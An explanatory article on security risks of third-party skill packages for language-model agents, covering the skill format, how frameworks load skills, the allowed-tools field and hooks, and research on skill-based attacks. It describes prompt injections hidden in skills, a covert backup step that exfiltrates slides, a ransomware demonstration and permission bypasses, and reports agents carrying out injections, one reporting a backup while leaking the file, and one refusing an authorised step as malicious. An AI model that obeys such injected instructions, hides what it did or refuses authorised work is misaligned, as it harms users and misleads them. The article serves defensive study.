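# Security risks of loading third-party skill packages into language-model agents

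## What a skill package is and how an agent loads it

A skill package, or skill, is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts and other files, that a language-model agent loads to carry out a particular kind of task. There are skills for filling in PDF forms, reviewing code, preparing accounts and following a company's brand guidelines. Anyone can write one, and people install each other's skills from public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh, much as programmers install each other's software libraries. This creates a security risk because a stranger's instructions help direct the agent, and any programs included with them may run on the machine where the agent works.

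A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act, called the agent framework. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw are examples of frameworks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system takes in an observation, reasons about it, acts, and observes the result. The agent acts through tools, which are operations such as reading a file, fetching a web page or running a command. At each turn of the loop, the model works from its context, the text it is given. This includes the framework's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the results of earlier actions. Anyone who can add to the context therefore has some influence over the next action.

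### Inside a package

The running example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation of the company that created the format, is a small package for working with PDF files:

```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md           main instructions; the one file every skill must have
├── FORMS.md           a guide to filling in forms
├── REFERENCE.md       detailed technical reference
└── scripts/
    └── fill_form.py   a small program for form filling
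```

SKILL.md begins with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description. The description here covers what the skill does (extract text and tables, fill forms, merge documents) and when to use it (whenever the user is working with PDFs or mentions them). The rest of the file contains the instructions, which are a few lines on extracting text with the Python library pdfplumber and a pointer to FORMS.md for more advanced form filling.

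Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open document that defines the format, requires only a name (up to 64 characters) and a description (up to 1,024) in the header. The header may also include a licence, a compatibility note, arbitrary metadata and an experimental field, allowed-tools, for listing pre-approved tools. The instructions have no format restrictions. By convention, programs go in a scripts folder, further documentation in references, and templates or data in assets, but a package may contain any other file. The accompanying validation tool checks the header's syntax and naming, but not what the instructions would have an agent do.

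Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that no mechanism verifies that the instructions in SKILL.md match the description in the same file or stay within it. A package whose description is about PDFs can contain instructions about anything.

### From a request to a running script

Suppose a user has this package installed and asks the agent to fill in a PDF form. The agent loads the skill in stages because context space is limited. The format's designers call this progressive disclosure.

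In the first stage, at the start of a session and before the user types anything, the framework looks for folders that contain a SKILL.md file. According to the Agent Skills guide for framework developers, most agents running on a user's own computer search at least the user's home directory and the current project folder. Project skills can arrive with a code repository that the user has only just downloaded, so the guide suggests loading them only if the user has marked the folder as trusted. A framework can ignore this advice and still be compatible. By convention, when a project skill and a personal skill share a name, the agent uses the project skill.

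The framework then lists each skill's name and description for the model, usually in the system prompt. Each listing uses roughly 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so twenty skills use at most about 2,000. Loading their full instructions could use 100,000 tokens, at the recommended maximum of 5,000 per skill.

In most frameworks, the model then chooses a skill by comparing the request with the skill descriptions, without a keyword rule. The user can also call a skill by name, typically with a slash command. The model's choice is not very reliable. A working group at the Agentic AI Foundation, which now maintains the format, experimented with skills delivered over a network and found that models often ignored the listed skills and went straight to the tools, sometimes failing before they found the skill. Adding an instruction to read the skill first helped, but less as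 the context grew.

The choice also depends on the description that the package's author wrote, and the author can tailor it to likely requests. Li and colleagues write that the author controls both operands of the selection decision, but this is an overstatement because the request comes from the user.

When there are thousands of skills to choose from, even the list of descriptions is too long, so software must first search for relevant skills. *SoK*, a survey of skill systems (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes the common method. The software converts the request and every description into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and gives the model a shortlist of the skills whose vectors are closest to the request's, from which the model then picks.

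For the PDF form, the model chooses pdf-processing and issues a shell command that prints SKILL.md. The instructions enter the context only at this point, all at once, and may stay there longer than much of the surrounding conversation. Frameworks trim or summarise old messages when the context fills up, but the developers' guide recommends exempting skill text, because an agent that loses its instructions halfway performs worse without any visible error.

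The instructions point to FORMS.md for form filling, so the model reads that file too. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the same sequence for a similar PDF skill. If the user had asked only for a summary of the document's text, the model would not have read FORMS.md. The developers' guide also recommends letting the model read files in skill folders without a confirmation prompt each time, because the prompts would interrupt the work.

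Last, the model runs fill_form.py through the shell. Only the program's output enters the context, not its source code, and that output may be a single line reporting success. This saves tokens, and a program gives more repeatable results than a model working through the same steps in text. But Li and colleagues note that the agent sees a result without seeing what produced it. The model can read a script like any other file, but it has no reason to in the normal procedure.

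Code can run before this last stage. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, which lists 19 ways a skill can do harm, includes syntax that executes a command when the skill loads.

### Plugins, the Model Context Protocol and skills

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 for the Claude apps, its coding agent Claude Code and its developer platform. Its launch post, *Introducing Agent Skills*, warned that the feature lets Claude execute code and that users should keep to trusted sources. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that within weeks of the launch, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for the rival products Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. On 22 October 2026 it handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux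 Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

By then more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, had adopted skills, and Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones, in the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, attributes both figures to a single registry, skills.sh, so they presumably leave out many skills and installations elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to April 2026, had listed that registry at a little over 90,000 skills. A year after the launch, versioned releases of the standard and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still items on a proposed roadmap.

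Skills had two well-known predecessors. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, let the model call a company's web service. Each plugin came with a manifest, a machine-readable list of every operation and its parameters. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI applications to tool servers. Without it, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate pieces of software. Li and colleagues compare all three mechanisms on nine dimensions, four of which matter most here, and grade how exposed each design leaves the user.

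| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of instructions | Typed list of operations (mitigated) | Typed schemas, plus prose descriptions that the model reads (partially exposed) | Free prose (exposed) |
| Separation of instructions from data | Responses come back in a typed envelope (mitigated) | Typed calls, but results enter the context as text (partially exposed) | None (critically exposed) |
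| Binding declaration of capabilities | Operations outside the manifest are unreachable (mitigated) | Covers the tools, but not the server's own file and network access (partially exposed) | None; allowed-tools is optional and frameworks treat it differently (exposed) |
| Where code runs | The provider's servers (mitigated) | A remote server or the user's machine (partially exposed to exposed) | A managed environment or the user's machine (partially exposed to exposed) |

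Li and colleagues explain the second row by comparing skills with database queries. A programmer can send a query and a user's input through separate channels, so the database never treats the input as a command. A skill has no separate channel for data, so its instructions reach the model as the same kind of text as any web page or document the agent reads while following them.

As for the third row, a plugin could reach only what its manifest declared, whereas a skill can direct the agent to take any action open to it, including file operations, network calls and starting programs. The specification does not require a skill's description and header to declare every action the skill uses, or require a framework to limit the skill to the declared ones. Every installed skill can therefore use undeclared actions unless the framework blocks them. The allowed-tools field does not fix this. Claude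 Code applies it when authorising tools, but Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

The fourth row depends on the product rather than the skill format. On Anthropic's developer platform, a skill runs in a container with no network access and cannot install further software. In Claude Code, the same skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A claim that skills are dangerous or safe because of where their code runs therefore applies only to a particular deployment.

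These grades reflect the researchers' readings of specifications and vendor documentation, and they do not measure how often attacks succeed. They also rate plugins somewhat too favourably. The typed envelope limited which operations existed, but a plugin's response still reached the model as text and could influence which of those operations the model called. Still, plugin developers had to write a formal manifest and run a server, and OpenAI dropped plugins after low adoption. A skill needs only one text file, which explains much of the popularity of skills and their exposure to attack.

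### Who controls what, and what can go wrong

In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can write skills and publish them under any identity, change them after people have installed them, or take over an honest author's account and gain that author's users. The attacker can also inflate download counts, register software packages under names that a skill's scripts will fetch, and control web addresses that a skill reads. The attacker cannot alter the model or its training data, break encryption, force anyone to install a skill, or access the user's machine except through an installed skill.

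The user decides what to install and what to ask for, and can configure whatever isolation and permission settings the framework provides. A careful user, or a company's security team, can also read a package beforehand and monitor the agent's file and network activity, but reading the files does not reveal everything an agent will do with them across all requests. The framework, as specified, assumes without checking that the description is accurate, that the files on disk are still the ones the user approved, and that one approval at installation covers every later use.

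Some attackers exploit skills they did not write. Jiang and colleagues include the case in which hostile instructions in a web page or document lead the agent to misuse a legitimate skill.

Problem skills come in three kinds. A malicious skill is one whose author intends to harm the user or someone else, for instance a PDF skill whose instructions also have the agent send each document to an outside server. A vulnerable skill has a flaw that allows harm its author didn't intend. The third kind fetches material from external addresses, and Anthropic warns about it in particular in its documentation. Even if the author is honest and the skill is sound when installed, the material at those addresses can change later.

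The third kind is a conflicting sibling, a skill that serves the same broad purpose as the one needed but violates a requirement of the current request. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for both a map and a table of distances. One mapping skill computes both but returns only the map, so it fails the request. The same skill would be the right choice for a request for the map alone. The label therefore describes how a skill fits a particular request and doesn't imply that anyone acted maliciously.

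Three controls act on these problems at different points. Retrieval-time control selects which skills from a library to present to the agent for each request. Malicious-skill detection checks whether a package is harmful, by reading its files or observing a test run. Permission enforcement checks the agent's actions against rules outside the model and allows them, refuses them or holds them for approval. *SkillGuard* (2026) uses a manifest to declare the capabilities a skill may require and matches each tool call to a capability.

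## How skill instructions change the agent's context and plan

A skill can change what an agent does before any of the skill's scripts run. Once the agent has read SKILL.md, the skill author's instructions influence its plan along with the user's request.

### The same request with and without a skill

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the title on slide 4 of a presentation. The user has installed a presentation skill, and its author included a step for backing up files. The agent's plan might look like this:

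| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Open the file | Read the skill's editing guide, check that a particular library is installed, open the file |
| Edit | Change the title and save | Change the title by the guide's method and save |
| Check | Look at slide 4 again | Turn every slide into an image and look for overflowing text |
| Finish | Tell the user | Copy the file to the backup location, then tell the user |

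The request is the same in both columns. Without the skill, the model has to divide the job into steps using the request and what it learned in training. SKILL.md supplies those steps. It also defines normal preparation and checking, so an agent that skips the image check now seems to have done the job badly. The editing guide adds a second file, which may contain further instructions. The backup is a condition the user never stated, because under SKILL.md the job isn't finished until a copy exists. So far, the agent has used a tool only to read SKILL.md.

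Real skills contain all of these elements. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) classified the contents of 238 SKILL.md files from popular code repositories. It found step-by-step instructions in 49% of the files, rules for the agent in 39%, prerequisites in 31%, pointers to reference files in 31% and a checklist for reviewing the result in 13%. Only 1.3% explained which instruction takes priority if two conflict. Its automated checker, which is only moderately accurate, flagged 77% for giving the agent no way to ask for human feedback. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) also describes numbered workflows that run from start to finish, often with branches for different situations, and it found prohibitions in 45% of skills.

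### Why "ignore instructions found in data" does not help

In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in an email or web page that the agent reads while doing something else. The agent needs only the facts in that text, so developers can have it ignore any instructions there. Some defences mark outside text with special delimiters or train the model to disregard commands inside the marked part. Others scan the text for anything that looks like a command. A stricter design uses the user's request to fix the sequence of actions before the agent reads any outside text.

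A skill consists of instructions, so the rule cannot separate good instructions from bad ones. An agent that ignored every instruction in SKILL.md would get no benefit from the skill, and an agent that trusted the whole file would accept the backup step along with the rest. A detector that looks for instructions would flag every line. Fixing the plan in advance also fails, because people install skills to supply part of the plan. Li and colleagues trace the missing boundary to the specification, so every framework that follows the format has the same problem.

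The wording of an instruction is also a poor guide to its effect. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instructions that loosen or tighten human oversight, includes a constructed skill for publishing software releases. A phrase about pushing a release without confirmation appears twice in the skill. The phrase removes a human check when it is in the list of steps, but requires one when it is under the heading "Never".

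An alternative is to tell the model that the user's instructions outrank the skill's, but this only resolves direct contradictions. If the user has said that the presentation must not leave the computer, the ranking rules out an upload. The user in the example said nothing about backups, so the ranking doesn't prevent one from being uploaded.

Whether the backup is acceptable depends on facts that SKILL.md cannot establish. The agent needs to know where the copy goes, who controls that location, whether someone with the authority to decide has approved it for this kind of file, and whether the slides contain anything confidential. The agent should make the copy if the user's employer runs the server and requires a copy of every edited file, but the same step leaks the document if the server belongs to a stranger. The word "backup" is no evidence either way, and even an honest author writing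 for many users can't know what each of them has authorised. If the agent lacks these facts, it can ask, or skip the copy and tell the user.

### From one demonstration to Skill-Inject

The backup step comes from the first published attack of this kind, which Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko described in October 2025 in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They added an instruction to Anthropic's own skill for editing PowerPoint files, telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. Claude Code made the requested edit, ran the script and reported that it had made a backup. Network restrictions in Claude's web version blocked the script, but the researchers adapted the instruction so that a link in the agent's reply contained a password from the slides. They argued that defences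 based on detecting instructions in data are by definition invalid for skills. They showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) followed in February with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing agents. It uses 23 skills for work such as document editing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. In each test, the researchers insert a hostile instruction, called an injection, into an otherwise legitimate skill and give the agent an ordinary task to do in an isolated container. A second model then examines the agent's answer, the files and the record of shell commands, and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the injection.

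The benchmark has 30 obvious injections and 41 contextual ones, which the researchers combined with tasks to make 202 pairs. The obvious injections do things no user would want, such as deleting all the user's files, encrypting them for ransom or sending phishing messages to every contact. They are called obvious because of their harm, though the text may disguise it. For example, one injection describes deleting files as an integrity check. The contextual injections, including the backup step, would be acceptable in some settings.

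The researchers add a policy to the agent's standing instructions to settle whether a contextual action is acceptable. One version authorises the action, so carrying it out is correct, and the other forbids it. For the backup, the first policy approves copies to the central server and the second prohibits transfers to unapproved destinations. A third condition has no policy, which leaves it ambiguous whether the action is acceptable.

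The researchers ran each model in its maker's own framework: Codex CLI for the GPT models, Claude Code for Sonnet, Opus and Haiku, and Gemini CLI for Gemini. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent carried out the injection, for the eight models with results on both kinds.

| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
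| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives a higher range, 41% to 79%, for contextual injections without a policy. The reported number of tests also varies within the paper.

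GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 each completed 96% of the users' tasks in the no-policy condition, so an agent can resist many injections and still be useful. Haiku 4.5's low rates are less reassuring because it completed only 65% of the tasks.

Forbidding the action reduced the rate for all eight models in the table, by 4 points (Gemini 3 Pro) to 34 points (GPT-5.2-Codex). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not in the table, the rate rose slightly. The wording may have weakened the effect, since the sample policy in the paper never mentions skills and opens by telling the agent that some actions may seem ambiguous but are necessary. However, *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) reran Skill-Inject's injections on Sonnet 4.5 and found a similar result. A general security policy lowered the attack success rate from 36.0% to 26.6%, and a more targeted one lowered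 it to 23.0%. Neither policy reduced the agent's success at the users' tasks.

Attackers can also make a one-line injection more likely to succeed by trying it at different positions in the skill file or by moving the harmful action into a script. Schmotz and colleagues tested a smaller set of obvious injections against Sonnet 4.5, placing each at five positions in the file. At least one attempt succeeded for 67% of these injections. Changing the user's task made no significant difference. Moving the harmful action into a script raised the average success rate of contextual injections from 54% to 72%.

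A skill's description is already in the agent's context when the user makes a request. Attackers who controlled the description had more success, even when a policy forbade the action. Across three models, adding a hostile sentence to the description raised the average attack success rate under that policy from 26.1% to 43.7%, close to the 46.8% measured with neither the policy nor the sentence.

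### The missing authorization

Opus 4.5 carried out fewer contextual injections when the policy authorised them than when it forbade them. In one test, the agent set up a code repository as the user had asked, refused the injected step, and called both the step and the policy malicious. Its suspicion was understandable, because a policy that happens to approve an unusual step in a skill could be part of the same attack, but the agent would also have refused a company that really wanted the step. The Gemini 3 models followed the authorising policy far more often, and also carried out many actions that the other policy forbade.

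The same problem appeared when the researchers asked models whether they would recommend a skill after reading it. Opus 4.5 recommended 97% of the clean skills and 4% of the injected ones. It recommended none of the injected skills when a policy authorised the injected action. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 68% of them with such a policy, but it had also recommended 35% without any policy.

Schmotz and colleagues conclude that the agents' main failing is the lack of an "explicit, grounded notion of context and authorization" for the actions that skills request. They recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each skill only the capabilities it needs, and authorising actions with outside effects based on the task. The Opus result supports this conclusion better than the high success rates do. A policy in the prompt is still text, so its effect depends on whether the model treats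 it as trustworthy. Checks outside the model can reduce this dependence. *SkillGuard*, for example, lowered the success rate of contextual injections in skills from 35.3% to 20.7%.

The researchers also expect that larger models will not solve the problem, but their data are mixed. Opus 4.5 resisted attacks far better than Sonnet 4.5, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 had the lowest attack success rates of all.

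### Results with newer models

Newer models inspect skills more critically, but attacks still often succeed. Hao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill, Two Masters*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 25 Skill-Inject tasks. One attack followed Skill-Inject's approach of adding instructions and a script. The agent inspected the added code in 52% of runs and expressed suspicion in 50%. In one case it created the calendar event the user wanted, read the added maintenance script and refused to run it because it would have deleted an unrelated file. The harmful effect still occurred within two attempts in 44.7% of cases.

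An attack devised for the study put the harmful action behind code that was useful for the task. It succeeded in 71.8% of cases, and the agent inspected the code in fewer than 6% of runs. Sonnet 5.5 appears fairly good at rejecting steps unrelated to the request but much weaker when the step also helps the user. The same attack succeeded in 71% to 86% of cases on a larger set of Skill-Inject tasks with Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each in a different framework.

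These figures cannot be compared directly with the rates for the 2025 models, because Hao and colleagues used different harmful actions, gave each attack two attempts and allowed the attacker to change more of the package. They still show that the problem persists in newer models. However, Haiku and Flash are their makers' lighter models, so the results do not establish how the strongest current models would do.

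Low success rates can also make agents look more resistant than they are. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark with 879 attack samples, attributes most of the apparent safety to agents that never opened the file containing the injection. Hao and colleagues saw a similar case in which Sonnet 5.5 rewrote a user's database query without using the skill. The run was safe, but the agent had not evaluated the injection, and a different request might have led it to load the skill. Most of these tests plant malicious text in benign packages, while *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) uses 263 risky skills from public marketplaces.

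### Skills and refusals

The user is the victim in all of these attacks, but a skill can also affect whether an agent refuses a harmful request from its own user. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *HarmfulSkillBench* with 200 skills whose stated purpose breaks AI companies' usage policies. They took 138 from the registries ClawHub and Skills.Rest and wrote the other 62 to cover kinds of harm that are rare in registries. In the full set, 130 skills serve prohibited uses such as fraud and cyberattacks. The other 70 serve high-risk professional uses such as medical or legal advice, which the benchmark counts as acceptable only with human review and disclosure that AI was involved.

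The researchers gave six models a conversation in which the agent had just read the skill, followed by a harmful request. In a second test, they made the same request without the skill. In a third, they stated no harmful task and asked the models to read the skill and plan how to carry out its purpose. The table shows the average refusal rate and a harm score from 0 (safe) to 1.

| | Harmful request, no skill | Same request with the skill | Request only to plan the skill's use |
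|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, all skills | 59.6% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| Refusals, prohibited uses | 91.3% | 65.0% | 14.7% |
| Refusals, high-risk uses | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Harm score, all skills | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The skill lowered refusals only for prohibited uses, since the models almost never refused the high-risk ones. The effect varied widely by model. For prohibited uses, GPT-4o's refusals fell from 84% to 26% when the skill was present. GPT-5.4-Mini still refused 99% of the explicit requests but only 51% of the requests to plan.

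Jiang, Zhang and colleagues infer that the models can recognise the harm but don't refuse when the request is framed as reading an installed skill and planning its use. That is plausible, because in half of the prohibited cases a model that had agreed to plan refused once the user stated the harmful task. But a user who only asks for a plan also shows less sign of bad intent, so the 9.8% doesn't measure the effect of the skill alone. Comparing the first two columns is fairer.

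For high-risk uses, the share of answers that recommended review by a qualified person fell from 30% to 16% when the skill was present. When the user explicitly asked for this recommendation, at least 94% of answers included it on average, so the models could add this safeguard but usually left it out when not asked.

The benchmark covers plans but not their execution, and the researchers turned off or minimized the models' extended reasoning. They did not test a harmless skill of similar length, so the extra text could explain some of the fall in refusals.

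Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of control in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, using skills that contained only legitimate procedures and letting the agents act in test environments. Across five models and three benchmarks, adding skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average. It also raised the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests in which the agent took at least one forbidden action, by 10.3 points. In one example, an agent without a skill refused to microwave a mobile phone. With ordinary procedural guidance, it recognised the danger but still microwaved the phone.

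The unsafe action rate averaged 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, 43.4% with randomly chosen harmless skills and 53.4% with skills relevant to the request, so extra text cannot explain the whole effect. In a further test on Qwen3-30B, Zhang and colleagues removed the procedures from the skills and kept the descriptions. This cut the rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark, while removing the descriptions had mixed effects. The written steps seem to cause much of the effect. As the slide example suggests, they give the model a next action to take, whatever the purpose of the request. All five models are small, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

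## How a loaded skill gains and uses the agent's permissions

A skill can add a step to the agent's plan, but the agent can carry out that step only if it has permission. People may mean three things when they say that a skill changes those permissions. The table gives an example of each for the PDF skill.

| What happens | Example | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses authority it already has | The instructions have the agent read another document in the project folder, which needs no approval | Nothing |
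| The agent obtains a new approval | The agent asks to run fill_form.py and the user agrees | That command may run, once or from then on |
| The skill alters the settings that govern later approvals | A script adds a rule that lets every shell command run without a prompt | The framework no longer asks, even during work that has nothing to do with PDFs |

A skill usually has no account, password or privileges of its own, so it acts through the agent and uses the agent's existing permissions by default. When fill_form.py runs on a developer's laptop, the operating system treats it as a program the developer started, so it can open the developer's files and connect to the internet unless something confines it. In Anthropic's hosted container, the same script can reach only what is in the container. The damage a skill could do therefore can't be judged from its package alone.

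Claude Code has since gained settings that isolate commands from the network and from other files, but users have to turn them on. Li and colleagues point out that because skills don't have to declare what they use, neither a user nor an auditing tool can determine whether a given level of isolation is adequate.

### The allowed-tools field

The experimental allowed-tools field in a skill's header can give the agent more freedom than the user's settings do. The Agent Skills specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run". Its example includes git commands, commands for the data-processing program jq, and file reading. The specification doesn't specify how long the approval lasts, whether the agent may use unlisted tools, or what happens if the field conflicts with the user's settings. The day after the standard came out, Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified"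 and gave this field as an example.

The name suggests that only the listed tools are allowed, but the definition suggests that the framework doesn't have to ask before running them. Framework developers have adopted both readings, as the documentation from Anthropic and Docker shows.

| Framework | Tools on the list | Tools not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The agent can use them without asking until the user's next message | Still available, under the user's normal settings |
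| Docker Agent (its version of the field, for skills that run as a separate sub-agent) | The sub-agent can use those that the main agent has | The list excludes the main agent's other tools |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | No effect | No effect |

The field restricts the agent's tools in Docker Agent, but in Claude Code a longer list only gives the agent more freedom. Li and colleagues describe the field as a restriction that Claude Code honours and the SDK ignores, which is wrong about Claude Code. A skill author who wants to remove tools in Claude Code has to use a separate field, disallowed-tools, which is not part of the open standard.

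In Claude Code, the author of a skill can write both a command and its approval. Anthropic's documentation includes a chart-drawing skill whose allowed-tools entry approves only the exact command in its instructions, so the script runs without a prompt. Another example skill in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* draws a map of a code repository. It pre-approves every command beginning with python3, although it needs to run only one script. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way and advises users to review the allowed-tools field. A user's own rules still take precedence if they forbid a command or require a prompt for it, and an organisation can have Claude Code ignore the field in personal and project skills.

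In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that a project skill's allowed-tools list took effect only after the user had marked the folder as trusted. By late November, the same page stated that the list applies regardless of trust, even when Claude Code runs unattended in a folder the user has never trusted. Either the product changed or the earlier description was wrong. In both cases, a user who relied on the August text would now be less protected than they thought.

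A skill can include commands that run while it loads, and Claude Code never asks the user to approve them. It checks each command against the permission rules and normally stops loading the skill if no rule allows the command, but the skill's own allowed-tools list can supply the missing permission. The command then runs without the model choosing to run it, unless a stricter rule blocks it.

### One approval and the consent gap

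Li and colleagues argue that skills depend on a single approval that creates lasting trust. Users who install a skill judge it by the actions it declares in its description and header, and by whatever they read of SKILL.md at the time. On this argument, they actually grant it every action open to the agent. The consent gap is the set of actions that are open to the agent but that the skill doesn't declare. For example, the PDF skill declares that it reads PDFs and fills in forms, but the agent may also be able to delete files and send data over the network.

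Three properties of the approval make the gap worse. The approval carries over to later sessions. It covers reversible and irreversible actions alike. It also applies to the skill rather than to a particular version, so it remains in effect if an attacker changes the instructions after installation.

This argument concerns products more than the format. The specification contains no approval step and assigns skills no level of trust, so a framework can ask for approval as often as its developers like and still follow the standard. Li and colleagues are right that the standard does not require a second approval, but that does not mean a skill never needs one.

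In *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (2025), Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, describes how she modified a skill for making animated GIFs that Anthropic had published as open source. She added a small function that looked like a finishing step for the image but downloaded and ran another program. In a controlled test environment, that program was the MedusaLocker ransomware, and it encrypted the files there. Cherny reports that this all happened under the skill's initial approval, with no second prompt, log entry or warning.

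In its strictest mode, Claude prompted the user to review and approve code before it ran. The prompts showed the skill's main script but not the program it would download. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) likewise reported that Claude reviewed the visible code but could not see what came later.

Cato reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are meant to execute code, that users see a warning before a skill runs, and that they are responsible for using only skills they trust. Cherny agreed that running code is essential to skills but objected that the approval extended to actions the user could not see.

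The demonstration is good evidence that one approval can cover far more than the user expects. It is weaker evidence that trust lasts, because Cherny does not describe a test in a later session or with a SKILL.md that changed after approval. But the downloaded program could have changed at any time, so the user's approval was never tied to fixed content. There were no outside victims, and a single demonstration does not establish a success rate.

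Li and colleagues also overstate how hidden the attack was. They write that the agent had no basis for judging the script because its source code never entered the context. But in Cherny's account, Claude displayed the main script, and the function that fetched and ran outside code was in the skill's visible files. A careful reviewer could have asked what the function was downloading.

### When the framework asks about each action

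Some frameworks ask for approval repeatedly, which is the most direct challenge to the single-approval argument. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings require approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* adds that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Even if text in a skill persuades the model to attempt an action, Claude Code still applies the check.

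This considerably narrows the consent gap for actions the agent takes one at a time. If SKILL.md contained an instruction to delete a folder, the user would normally see the command before it ran and could refuse it. However, file reads and a built-in set of read-only commands need no approval.

When the user approves the command that starts fill_form.py, that approval still covers everything the script does once it is running. Cherny's ransomware needed only this approval. A rule against reading a certain file applies to the agent's own file tools and to common commands such as cat, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Preventing the script from reading the file requires a sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

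Approvals can also outlast the action that prompted them. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can choose not to be asked again, and Anthropic gives the example of approving all commands that start with "npm test". This choice is permanent within the project for shell commands but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits. The saved rule matches the text of a command, not the contents of the program it starts, so it would still apply if an attacker later replaced the script. Claude Code also picks up edits to an installed SKILL.md during a session, and Anthropic's documentation describes no new approval for the changed instructions.

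Many users do not want to answer all these prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts prevent people from starting a long task and walking away, and that some developers turn off the checks altogether with the --dangerously-skip-permissions option. A skill in such a session has nearly as much access as Li and colleagues describe. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier model reviews proposed actions in place of the user.

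The single-approval argument is therefore largely right about agents that run without prompts and scripts that run outside a sandbox, but it is too strong for skills in general. In Claude Code's default mode, a user who reads each prompt and never grants permanent approval keeps a good deal of control over what the agent does directly.

### Changing the rules for later approvals

A skill that changes the permission settings can affect work that doesn't use the skill. Claude Code partly protects against this. According to Anthropic, it does not automatically approve writes to a set of protected locations unless the user started the session in a way that allows bypassing permissions. Bypass mode skips the prompts for writing to .claude, the folder that holds a project's settings, but rules that forbid an action still apply.

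Claude Code also officially lets skills influence later actions through hooks, which are commands that the framework runs automatically at set moments. A skill can register hooks in its header. Some run just before a permission prompt would appear and can let the action proceed without one. Once the agent has used the skill, its hooks keep running for the rest of the session, whereas approvals from allowed-tools end with the user's next message. Claude Code limits what skill hooks can do, and they cannot override a rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt.

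Li and colleagues describe two flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research, a security company's research group, disclosed in February 2026. A downloaded project could contain settings that ran shell commands when the agent started, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. Project settings could also redirect the agent's traffic, including its login tokens, to an attacker's server. Updates to Claude Code fixed both flaws. These attacks used project settings rather than SKILL.md, but a malicious skill with write access could try to plant similar settings.

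Agents read standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md at the start of each session. A skill that can write to these files can influence sessions in which it is never loaded. Editing them changes what the agent tries to do, but not what the framework allows.

### Flaws in the code that checks permissions

Every prompt and rule depends on code in the framework working correctly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this code in OpenClaw, including the parts that load skills, start tools and check permissions. These parts all run with the agent's full privileges, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one of them. A harmless skill can become dangerous if, for example, the loader runs the skill's setup code before the permission check.

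The researchers, from the University at Buffalo, started with 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered usable source code for 446. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high severity. The largest class was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories, in which someone could get around a check on what they were allowed to do. Another 31 involved path traversal, where someone can make the software reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 involved command injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a shell command.

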